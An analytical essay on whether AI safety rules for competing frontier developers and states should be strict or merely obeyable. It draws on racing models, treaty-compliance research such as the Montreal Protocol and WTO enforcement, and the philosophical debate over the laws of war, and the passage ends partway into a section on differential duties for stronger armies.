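# Ideal versus obeyable safety norms for competitive AI developers

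## What makes a safety rule ideal or obeyable

AI safety norms are rules of conduct for the companies and governments that build or oversee advanced AI. Some are laws, and many are only public promises. They mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A typical norm requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, guard it against theft, or stop work on it if the danger grows too large.

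A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, whether or not it is law. One example is the rule that a developer should publish a safety policy and follow it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US companies promised world leaders that they would do this, and California and New York later wrote a similar duty into law, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

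An ideal safety norm is strict enough that risk would stay acceptably low if everyone followed it. One example is a rule requiring every frontier developer to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by a hostile state. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone.

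An obeyable norm is one that self-interested parties will follow, given what their rivals do. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, looks like an attempt at one. According to the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), its terms include internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no penalties and no limit on how fast a company develops AI. It is too early to know whether the signatories will keep to the accord, but nothing in those terms would obviously make a company fall behind its rivals.

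*Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini 2012) draws a related contrast in political philosophy between theories that assume everyone does their part and theories about what to do when others don't. Valentini treats whether a theory should respect the limits of what is feasible as a separate question. An ideal norm assumes that everyone does their part, but it can still be feasible. For example, the leading developers could all delay their next models by a year if they chose to. The obstacle is that each expects the others not to.

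### Demands, compliance and effect

People who argue about whether safety rules work often conflate three questions: how much a rule requires, how many parties follow it, and how much it changes their behavior.

A rule's depth is how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is easy to misjudge from the rule's text. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that Russia's economy had collapsed since then, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

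Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason for it. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch limits at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, according to Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, but the limits did little to change what whalers did. Evidence also emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. High compliance may only show that parties agreed to rules they already meant to follow, a selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

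The effect of a rule is the difference between what parties do with the rule in place and what they would have done without it. A party can therefore break a rule that has changed its behavior, or comply with one that has had no effect. Meyer argues that human rights treaties may improve a government's conduct over the years even though the government is in breach at any given moment. Similarly, an AI developer that promises six months of safety testing and does four has broken the rule, but the rule has still quadrupled its testing if the developer would otherwise have done one month.

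Observers can, at least in principle, check whether a company complies with a rule by comparing its conduct with the text. The rule's effect, which is what bears on risk, is harder to establish because observers can't see what the company would have done without the rule. They have to infer that from the company's earlier conduct or from the conduct of similar companies without such a rule.

### Why slowing down alone is costly

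A frontier developer that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone else. If one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, its competitors face pressure to cut theirs. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the likely result is that all of them spend less on safety than they would prefer and hold about the same relative positions as before.

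Gan puts this into a model. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all three, and a commercial prize is more likely to go to a company that arrives early. The model gives a hurdle for delay, which is how much one more month of waiting must reduce the cumulative danger before a company will accept it. For companies under a common rule the hurdle is simply *r*, the monthly discount rate. For a company in a race it is

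$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of companies, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The first term is larger than *r* because each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The second term is there because a company that waits hands better odds to its rivals. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the racing hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month, some 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

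In the model, if one of the three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its two rivals ease off only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, the probability would fall to 6%, but a voluntary pledge to do so would not hold because each would gain by speeding up again.

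These figures describe a scenario. The 75% comes from a forecasting group's worked example, and Gan chose *κ* to make the companies race at an assumed speed, so the size of the second term is close to an assumption. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, the racing hurdle is still higher than the common one, but by a factor of about 7 instead of 33. Lone restraint is not useless in the model, since 18 percentage points is a large reduction for one company to achieve, but it achieves far less than a common rule and requires a sacrifice that the company has little reason to make.

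There is some experimental evidence that people in a race behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The response to an opponent's last move fits the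 racing argument, but both patterns come from exploratory analysis, and company boards may not behave like participants in a game.

States face the same problem, and no higher authority can enforce agreements between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system to avoid lagging behind a rival. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

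### How developers write their promises

Most developers set out their own norms in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one. The frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments, which are promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model shows a certain ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Once tests find that ability, the developer must tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor it in real time.

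An if-then commitment requires little of a developer until a model reaches the threshold, which helps explain why rivals were willing to sign such commitments. What it requires after that depends largely on the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one promise to halt development and finds that it applies only after a model has crossed the critical threshold, when the dangerous model already exists. The developer could also lift the halt by specifying the safeguards needed, without proving that they are sufficient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

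A unilateral commitment is a promise that holds whatever competitors do. Many promises that look unilateral contain an escape clause that lets a party relax its promise if rivals do not match it. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework had one in a footnote. As Williams and Freund describe it, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the framework's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

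Escape clauses make a promise easier to keep, but if every developer's promise has one, all of them can keep their word while none holds back. Smith describes a similar case from moral philosophy in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*. Three factories share a river that stays healthy as long as no more than one of them dumps its waste there. Each owner follows the rule that a factory should burn its waste if exactly one of the others is dumping, and otherwise dump. All three obey the rule if one dumps and two burn, which keeps the river healthy, but they also obey it if all three dump, which ruins the river.

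Conditional promises can lead to the good outcome or the bad one, depending partly on what each party can see and do. Reciprocity means keeping a rule as long as the other side does, and breaking it if the other side breaks it. It requires verification, a way for others to check whether a party is keeping the rule. Gan notes that a company improves its odds of winning by secretly speeding up, even when everyone else complies. Enforcement is the broader term for any penalty that follows a breach, such as a damaged reputation, retaliation or a fine.

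### Five developers, two rules

An invented example shows how the choice between a strict rule and a modest one depends on compliance. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^5, or 59.0%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41.0%.

A modest rule cuts each follower's risk from 10% to 8%. All five developers follow it, so the total risk falls to 34.1%. A strict rule cuts each follower's risk to 2%, but some developers will ignore it and stay at 10%.

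| Developers following the strict rule | Total risk | Compared with the modest rule (34.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | worse |
| 1 | 35.7% | worse |
| 2 | 30.0% | better |
| 3 | 23.8% | better |
| 4 | 17.0% | better |
| 5 | 9.6% | better |

The strict rule does worse than the modest one if only one developer follows it, but better if two do. The objection that hardly anyone will follow a strict rule therefore succeeds only if fewer than two out of five developers would follow it.

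In practice, nobody knows in advance how many developers will follow a rule. If the strict rule will attract either two developers or none, it needs about a 63% chance of attracting the two to have a lower expected risk than a modest rule that everyone is certain to keep. If it will attract either all five or none, a 22% chance is enough. The strict rule can therefore be the better choice even when universal compliance is unlikely, which is a serious argument for strictness.

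Smith argues that a moral code may do the most good when not quite everyone accepts it, because the burden of winning over the last few people can outweigh the benefit. She would compare codes at the level of acceptance where each does the most good. The code that does best in that comparison may not be the one that would do best if everyone accepted it.

The example makes simplifying assumptions that could change the answer. One is that developers who ignore the strict rule carry on as before. If one developer's restraint led the other four to hurry, and their individual chances rose from 10% to about 11.9%, the whole benefit would vanish. In Gan's model, rivals can hurry more or less in response, depending on how large the prize is. The example also treats the two rules as alternatives. If one developer followed the strict rule and the other four followed the modest one, the total risk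 would be 29.8%, slightly lower than with two strict followers and three developers with no rule. Each follower in this example reduces the total risk whatever the others do, unlike in the river case, where one owner's restraint achieves nothing once the other two are dumping.

### The claim and what would test it

The claim under test is that competing developers and states ignore strict safety rules and follow modest ones. People who make this claim usually conclude that modest rules are the ones worth writing. This follows only if obeying modest rules changes behavior enough to matter.

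Evidence for the claim would be cases in which parties refused, weakened or broke a deep rule because a rival stood to gain, but kept a shallower rule on the same subject. The evidence would be stronger if keeping the shallower rule had required them to give something up, because a company that keeps a promise when no competitor is close behind gives little evidence of what it will do under pressure.

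The claim would be in doubt if rivals had kept a deep rule for years while each could gain by breaking it, or if they had dropped modest rules as soon as those rules began to constrain them. A strict rule that parties often broke could also count against the claim if their conduct moved much closer to what the rule required. If a modest rule only recorded what everyone was already doing, perfect compliance would support the claim but would not strengthen the case for modest rules.

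The relevant group for measuring compliance is everyone whose conduct affects the risk, including those who refused to sign. A strict treaty can have perfect compliance among its members because the states with the most to lose never joined.

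## Why more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement

Governments seem to keep most of the international agreements they sign, although few carry serious penalties. One explanation is that states are generally inclined to keep their word. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, take this as their starting assumption. They find it more useful than the assumption that states break agreements whenever it suits them, but they don't claim to have proved it, because they think nobody can measure the general level of compliance.

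In their view, most breaches are not deliberate. A treaty's wording may be vague, a government may lack the money or staff to comply, or economic and social changes may overtake the treaty. Other members should therefore treat a breach as a problem to solve together. They can clarify the text, settle disputes, pay for technical help and make each member's conduct easier to see.

People who hold this view, known as the managerial school, also have practical objections to punishment. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against weak states, which makes them look unfair. Retaliation can set off further retaliation. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell adds that when a state answers a breach by breaking the treaty itself, it harms the members who complied and may not hurt the offender enough to change its behavior. Mitchell's objection applies directly to AI,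 because a developer that responds to a rival's hasty release by cutting its own safety testing increases the danger for everyone.

### Orchestras that play easy pieces

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the managerial school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They agree that compliance is high and enforcement is rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They argue that most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway, so states have little to gain by cheating.

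They illustrate the mistake with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, and a neighboring district has not. She attends fifteen concerts in each, counts the mistakes, finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn little about the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes.

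States rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. This selection problem makes some of the managerial school's evidence hard to interpret. For example, Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two centuries of US foreign relations that found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question of whether to keep it. The number may be low because the United States was a faithful partner, or because it seldom made commitments that later went against its interests.

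Agreements that demand a lot are a better test, because many of them should work without enforcement if the managerial school is right. Downs and colleagues find few such agreements in arms control, and in trade, penalties grew as the rules became stricter. Under the GATT, the old world trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. If the losing country neither changes its policy nor pays compensation, the organization automatically authorizes retaliation.

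The history of oil pollution from tankers is less clear-cut, because both sides cite it. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. The managerial school attributes this to how easily inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

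Visibility and penalties increased together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. The case is still evidence that parties sometimes follow costly rules. Shipowners broke a rule that was hard to check, but they followed an expensive one that was easy to check once breaking it cost them more than it saved.

Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Such changes can make a demanding rule easy to keep by reducing what a party gains from breaking it. They still concentrate on enforcement because governments know more about how to impose penalties than about how to change prices or ideas.

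### When a rule enforces itself

The argument about depth has a simple mathematical form. Suppose two parties agree on a rule and deal with each other repeatedly. If one of them cheats, the other stops complying for a set number of periods, and both then return to the rule. No court or government is involved. The rule enforces itself if

$$G(d) \le L(d)\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T)$$

where *d* is the depth of the rule, *G* is the one-time gain from cheating, *L* is what the cheater loses in each period of punishment, and *T* is the number of those periods. The discount factor *δ* is how much a party values a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. In words, the one-time gain from cheating must not exceed the discounted loss during the punishment.

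The punishment only has to make the cheater lose at least as much as they gained by cheating. It doesn't have to be fair or match the offense. At a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment amount to 1.85 times one period's loss, and endless punishment amounts to 19 times that loss. Even a permanent breakdown of cooperation has a limited deterrent effect, because losses in the distant future count for little today.

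A more demanding rule is harder to sustain because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the rule. In the example Downs and colleagues use, each country starts with the tariff that suits it best, given what the other charges. A country loses almost nothing by making a small cut from that point, just as a small step from the top of a hill loses almost no height. Each further cut loses it more than the one before, while the benefit it gets from the other country's cuts grows more steadily. In their model, for small cuts, doubling the size of the cut quadruples the gain from cheating but only about doubles the benefit of the agreement.

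In a worked example by Downs and colleagues, both countries start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even endless punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%. These figures depend on the chosen utility functions. More generally, deeper cuts need stronger punishment whenever the parties start near their own preferred policy and find each further concession harder than the last.

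The managerial school could reply that real states seldom calculate in this way, and that officials may follow rules out of habit or duty. That would let a somewhat deeper agreement survive with weaker penalties, but the temptation to break agreements would still grow as they became deeper.

### What cheating would mean for an AI company

Suppose several frontier developers agree to spend six months testing each new model before they release it. A company that cheats by testing for only one month gets a head start, which could let it win customers first and use its new model to speed up its own research. In Gan's model of competition among three companies, a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a company's chance of winning the commercial prize from about 33% to 55%.

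The loss is what the company gives up once others respond to its violation. If its rivals also cut their testing, it no longer benefits from their caution, and a catastrophe that would destroy its business becomes more likely. Its lead may shrink too. Customers could also punish the company by leaving, or a government could fine it or block a release.

In Gan's model, the temptation to break an agreement grows as the agreement becomes more demanding, much as it does with tariffs. At the pace racing companies choose for themselves, none gains by going slightly faster or slower. As the agreed pace gets slower, each extra month of delay removes less danger, so each company has more reason to break the agreement. At the pace that would be best for all three companies together, another month removes far less danger than a company acting alone would need to make waiting worthwhile.

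A shallower rule can still be worth having. In the model, the best common rule that delays the arrival of the most advanced AI by at most 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The best rule without that limit lowers it to 6%. The shallower rule therefore achieves about 40% of the possible reduction, but only if all three companies follow it.

Punishment is probably a weaker deterrent in an AI race than in a tariff dispute. Countries expect to trade with each other for decades, whereas a company may think that one more lead will decide who dominates the industry. The table uses invented numbers to show the largest one-time gain each punishment can deter, as a multiple of the loss in one period. It compares a rivalry that lasts indefinitely with one that has a 20% chance of ending for good in each period.

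| Length of punishment | Rivalry lasts indefinitely | 20% chance per period that it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 2 periods | 1.85 | 1.34 |
| 5 periods | 4.30 | 2.36 |
| 10 periods | 7.62 | 2.96 |
| Endless | 19.00 | 3.17 |

The strongest possible threat loses about five-sixths of its force if the race may soon be over. Fines don't entirely solve this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that nobody can enforce a company's liability after an existential catastrophe, although it holds that the prospect of liability still deters beforehand. Penalties imposed before any harm occurs avoid this problem. Blocking a release because the developer skipped a test is one example, similar to detaining a tanker in port instead of suing its owner after a spill.

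### How the ozone treaty became stricter

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a modest agreement that grew into a demanding one. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Downs and colleagues call the protocol shallow. They argue that most of the reductions in emissions came before ratification, and they cite economists who concluded that the protocol formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make.

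That description may fit the first version, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But in June 1990, only 18 months after the protocol took effect, its members agreed in London to end that use by 2000. Two years later they moved the deadline to 1996. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Most of what the protocol achieved came after the 1987 version, so judging it by how little that version changed would have underestimated it.

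However, the protocol restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members from the beginning, so it doesn't show that an agreement can deepen without enforcement. Without those restrictions, a country that stayed out could have profited by making the chemicals that members had given up and selling them to members. Instead, staying out meant losing customers, and the loss grew with each new member. In the tariff model's terms, the restrictions reduced the gain from free-riding and added a penalty for it.

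It is uncertain how much the trade restrictions contributed. Chemical companies were developing substitutes at the same time, which made the stricter rules cheaper to follow. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, the kind of assistance the managerial school recommends. Probably all three mattered, but their effects cannot be cleanly separated.

The protocol's example supports starting with modest rules for AI, if those rules come with a way to tighten them and put companies that stay out at some disadvantage. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence meets part of this condition. According to Gan, its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and its text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. But nothing in it puts a company that refuses to sign at a disadvantage.

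### Whether stricter rules must lose members

A modest rule may also attract parties that would refuse a strict one. The usual worry is that a large group can agree only on what its most reluctant member will accept. In an example from Downs and colleagues, a plan to clean up the Mediterranean won consensus by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on assuming that every member must adopt the same level of policy. In a bargaining model where members can accept different levels, a broad agreement doesn't have to be shallow, because a reluctant country can join on easier terms without weakening what the others have promised. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries extra years to phase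 out CFCs.

Later research also complicates the trade-off between depth and participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013) that a single scale from shallow to deep is misleading because depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement's obligations are. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups settle for less depth in their first trade agreement, but that the trade-off should disappear in follow-up agreements. The ozone treaty fits this pattern.

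AI developers could also accept different duties, with the strictest tests for the company that has the most capable models. But a leading developer that accepts longer tests may lose its lead, whereas a country that phases out CFCs sooner than its neighbor doesn't usually lose its international standing as a result. Gilligan's result is a reason not to insist on identical rules, but it doesn't show whether close rivals would accept different ones.

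### What models of AI races add

Several researchers have modeled whether AI developers would keep safety promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers competing for a large prize. Skipping safety precautions saves money and, in the main example, makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but it may lead to a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. At that speed, if the chance of disaster is below about 33%, taking the risk is better even for the developers as a group. Above about 78%, safety is better for each developer individually. In between, the group would do better with safety, but competition favors taking the risk.

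The two developers can promise each other to be safe, but the promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses can take risks without penalty. One that promises and then cheats loses speed, and the partner that punishes it may also lose some speed. Successful strategies spread as developers copy each other.

In much of the middle range, a reciprocal strategy spreads. Developers who follow it promise safety, keep the promise if the other side has also promised, punish cheats, and take risks if the other side refuses to commit. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promise safety and then ignore the promise. Voluntary commitments work in this model because breaking one is punished. Many AI companies have made commitments that are much closer to promises with no sanction behind them.

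Han and colleagues also find that when the danger is low, punishing all risk-taking, even by developers that have promised nothing, can do harm by discouraging useful innovation. This supports modest rules, but it depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also hurt rivals or the public, fewer risks would be worth taking.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let a disaster end both companies' profits. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger appears when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. They ask when the companies would keep to the pace of safety research without any government making them. If the danger is constant once a company is ahead of safety, the answer depends on two thresholds:

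$$\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda > (1-g)\alpha$$

Here *λ* is the rate at which disaster occurs, *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of AI development, *α* is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower threshold, both companies do better by racing than by restraint, and they can't sustain a slower pace. Above the upper threshold, the danger is so great that a company would do better to slow down at least briefly even if its rival kept racing, so permanent racing can't be sustained either.

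Between the thresholds, either racing or restraint can last, because each company will do what the other does. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the danger is equivalent to 0.9. If its rival races throughout, a company with a small lead gets 1.5% less by slowing down for a while than by racing on. If the two start level and both keep pace with safety, each gets about 16% more than if both race. The threat of endless racing after any breach can keep both companies at that pace, like the permanent punishment in the tariff model.

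This partly contradicts the claim that deeper rules always need stronger penalties. If companies believe that racing puts them in enough danger, they may follow a strict rule out of self-interest. But both companies in the model have the same correct estimate of the danger, while real developers disagree about it. A company that thinks the risk is small will see little reason to slow down.

The threat is also less effective if companies can hide their progress. Developers often have internal models that are more capable than their released ones. In an extension of the model, a company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, so a cheat can build a lead before anyone responds. With the values above and a constant danger of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives about 0.61 units of time as the longest delay at which restraint can last. In that time, a company racing at full speed could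 add enough capability to more than triple its profits if its rival stood still. The units don't translate into months, but the result gives companies a reason to let outside evaluators see their unreleased models. If the danger is above the upper threshold, restraint can last however long the delay is.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same economists, treats stopping as irreversible. When the danger is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop only if its rival stops. If the companies can't observe each other well, each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

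Agreements between countries can also become harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that as computing power grows, countries have less time to respond to a secret advance. They then need closer monitoring to deter cheating, which may eventually cost more than they are willing to pay. Rivals may therefore become unable to keep a rule that they can keep this year.

Another approach is to reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests choosing the agreement under which defecting first would least increase a country's chance of winning the race. Gan describes an extreme version for companies, in which every developer immediately publishes its discoveries about AI capabilities. No company can then get ahead, and in the model all of them slow to the pace that is best for the group. In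 practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

Better monitoring deters cheating only if cheats face consequences. Downs and colleagues cite a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé titled "After Detection—What?", and that question is still open for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, doesn't specify what should happen after someone detects a violation.

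## Should the laws of war ask what morality asks?

War is a hard case for any rule that depends on rivals to keep it, because each side is trying to harm the other and outsiders can rarely stop them. It is also the case in which philosophers have argued most directly about whether rules should demand what is right or what people will obey.

Their dispute is about a rule that treats soldiers on both sides alike. International law forbids states from starting aggressive wars. But once a war begins, invading soldiers may lawfully kill defending soldiers, as long as the invaders follow the rules of fighting, such as the ban on targeting civilians.

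The philosopher Michael Walzer defended this equality on moral grounds in 1977, arguing that all soldiers lose their right not to be killed because they threaten others. Critics reply that people who threaten others for a good reason keep that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives the example of Kurdish soldiers who fought to rescue Yazidis from genocide. It would be strange if, by fighting, they had lost their right not to be killed by the people committing the genocide.

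### A moral wrong that the law should permit

Jeff McMahan, one of Walzer's main critics, thinks the law should keep this equality for now even though morality rejects it. His moral argument in *Laws of War* begins with ordinary self-defense. A robber whose victim fights back doesn't gain a right to kill the victim in self-defense. War differs from such fights only in scale and complexity, so the same principle applies. Soldiers who resist an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, so the invaders who kill them do wrong.

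One possible reply is that soldiers consent to the risk when they enlist. McMahan answers with the example of a young Pole who joins the army after the Nazis invade, and who wears a uniform to draw fire away from civilians, not to give the Nazis permission to shoot him. Another reply is that only states and their leaders are responsible for an unjust war. McMahan finds this absurd, because the Nazi leaders killed few people themselves and the soldiers who did the killing would bear no responsibility for it.

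A law that followed this morality would allow the defenders to kill the invaders but not the reverse. However, most soldiers on either side believe their own war is just, and no authority can correct a government that wrongly says so. Soldiers on the unjust side would claim every permission the law gave to the just side, so the law would fail to restrain them.

AI companies pose a similar problem. A rule that let the most responsible developer move fastest would restrain nobody if every developer believed it was the most responsible one.

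The same reasoning sometimes makes an obeyable law stricter than morality. McMahan thinks it could occasionally be right to kill a civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war. But a legal exception for such cases would be disastrous, because the unjust side would claim it too and the just side would use it too often. If people tend to judge their own case too favorably, a simple ban may work better than a rule with morally correct exceptions.

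If killing a soldier who is fighting a just war is murder, as McMahan supposes for the sake of argument, then a law that treats soldiers on both sides equally permits a form of murder to prevent worse things. He answers that permitting a wrong is different from committing one. Lawmakers who permit this wrong are creating conditions in which people will violate fewer rights overall, though he admits that more needs to be said.

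This answer works only if unequal laws would lead to more violations. They might, since soldiers who already faced prison for fighting would have less to lose by killing prisoners and more reason not to surrender. But the prospect of prison could also persuade some people not to join an unjust war. McMahan gives reasons to expect the first effect to be larger, but no cases that show it.

He also wants to narrow the gap between law and morality. Philosophers would first work out a better account of when a war is just, armies would teach it to soldiers, and states would write it into detailed law. An impartial international court would then rule on particular wars, preferably before or during them. Once soldiers could rely on its rulings, the law could begin to treat the two sides differently. The more modest rule would serve until then, because the stricter one is unworkable without such a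 court.

### Too lax for the conscientious, too strict for the selfish

Henry Shue also wants the same rules for both sides, but for a different reason. Walzer thought the law could treat soldiers equally because they are morally equal, while McMahan thinks they are not, so equal treatment is only a useful convention. Shue (2013), in *Laws of War, Morality, and International Politics*, argues that both wrongly assume the form of the law depends on the moral status of individual soldiers. In his view, the rules have to be the same because states claim the right to judge their own wars. The UN Security Council can formally rule that a state has used force improperly, but its permanent members can veto any ruling against themselves or their allies.

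To be workable, equal rules then have to satisfy two groups. People with moral commitments can respect the laws of war only if what the laws permit doesn't depart radically from basic morality. But self-interested parties are more tempted to break rules as the rules become stricter, other things being equal. Shue thinks the rules can satisfy both groups, although the conditions of war require considerable departures from morality.

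Models of compliance based on self-interest leave out the first of these limits. In those models, making a rule easier to follow can only help people keep it. On Shue's account, a rule can also become so permissive that decent people stop respecting it.

How much this matters depends on what those people do next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who reject the moral equality of soldiers think individuals should follow their conscience when it conflicts with the law. A soldier who refuses to carry out a legally permitted attack does not break the laws of war. But contempt for a lax rule may spread to the prohibitions in the same body of law. The limit also gives lawmakers little guidance in close cases, because it is hard to say when a considerable departure from morality becomes a radical one.

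The two philosophers also differ about how the law could improve. Shue argues that international law can't move far ahead of what states do, so the practice of war would have to change first. He sees no prospect of an institution with recognized authority to tell every state that it may not fight.

Even a good court might not be enough. Dill and Shue, in *Limiting the Killing in War*, point out that soldiers live under their own government's authority and hear its version of events. Some would doubt the court's ruling, and others would accept it but fight anyway, because their government could punish them much sooner than an international court could. This is a serious problem for McMahan's plan, since better information would not remove the pressure on soldiers to obey their government.

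### Leaving one way to win

Dill and Shue think that no set of rules could match the harm soldiers suffer to what they have done. Two people may make the same decision to join an unjust war, yet one comes home unhurt and the other paralyzed. They conclude that the rules should aim to limit killing as far as possible, without claiming that the remaining deaths are just.

They argue that states at war have already decided to try to win, so they would probably ignore a rule that made all effective military action illegal, and the rule would then prevent no harm. They conclude that the law should allow violence that is necessary for military victory, unless another rule forbids it.

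The word "necessary" could excuse almost anything, since a government might say that it had to bomb a city to break the enemy's morale. Dill and Shue limit it with a principle from the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. The declaration held that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. The law therefore has to leave open one way of winning, fighting those forces directly, but it doesn't have to allow other methods, even if they would work faster. The principle rules out deliberate attacks on civilians, including bombing cities to spread terror.

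This rule does not protect soldiers, but it requires states to abandon methods that might help them win. A state that could win only by attacking civilians would have to lose or not fight.

That last case exposes a weakness in the argument, because if parties ignore rules that leave them no effective way to fight, a party too weak to win lawfully has a reason to ignore this rule too. Dill and Shue reply that nobody has a right to a chance of military success, and that other states should help the weak by peaceful means or join in their defense. This is a good answer to the complaint that the rule is unfair, but it gives a desperate party little reason to obey.

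Walzer would allow an exception in a "supreme emergency", when attacks on civilians are the only way to save a community from destruction. Dill and Shue fear that such exceptions would undermine the whole rule, because almost every party to a war says it is defending itself. An escape clause in an AI company's safety promise carries the same risk if the company decides for itself when its rivals are dangerous enough to trigger it.

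The principle is clearest about whom soldiers may aim at. It is less helpful when an attack on a military target will also kill civilians nearby. The legal test is then whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Völkerrechtsblog's *How Law Can Make War Inhumane and Banal* argues that humanitarian law offers no reliable way to settle such conflicts and only vague guidance on what military necessity means.

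### Whether stronger armies should owe more

One response to unequal strength is to give the stronger side heavier duties. Trade and climate agreements often require more of rich countries than of poor ones, and Blum (2011), in *On a Differential Law of War*, asks whether the laws of war should do the same. A powerful army might then have to buy more precise weapons, send aid to enemy civilians, or accept more risk to its own soldiers to spare civilians.

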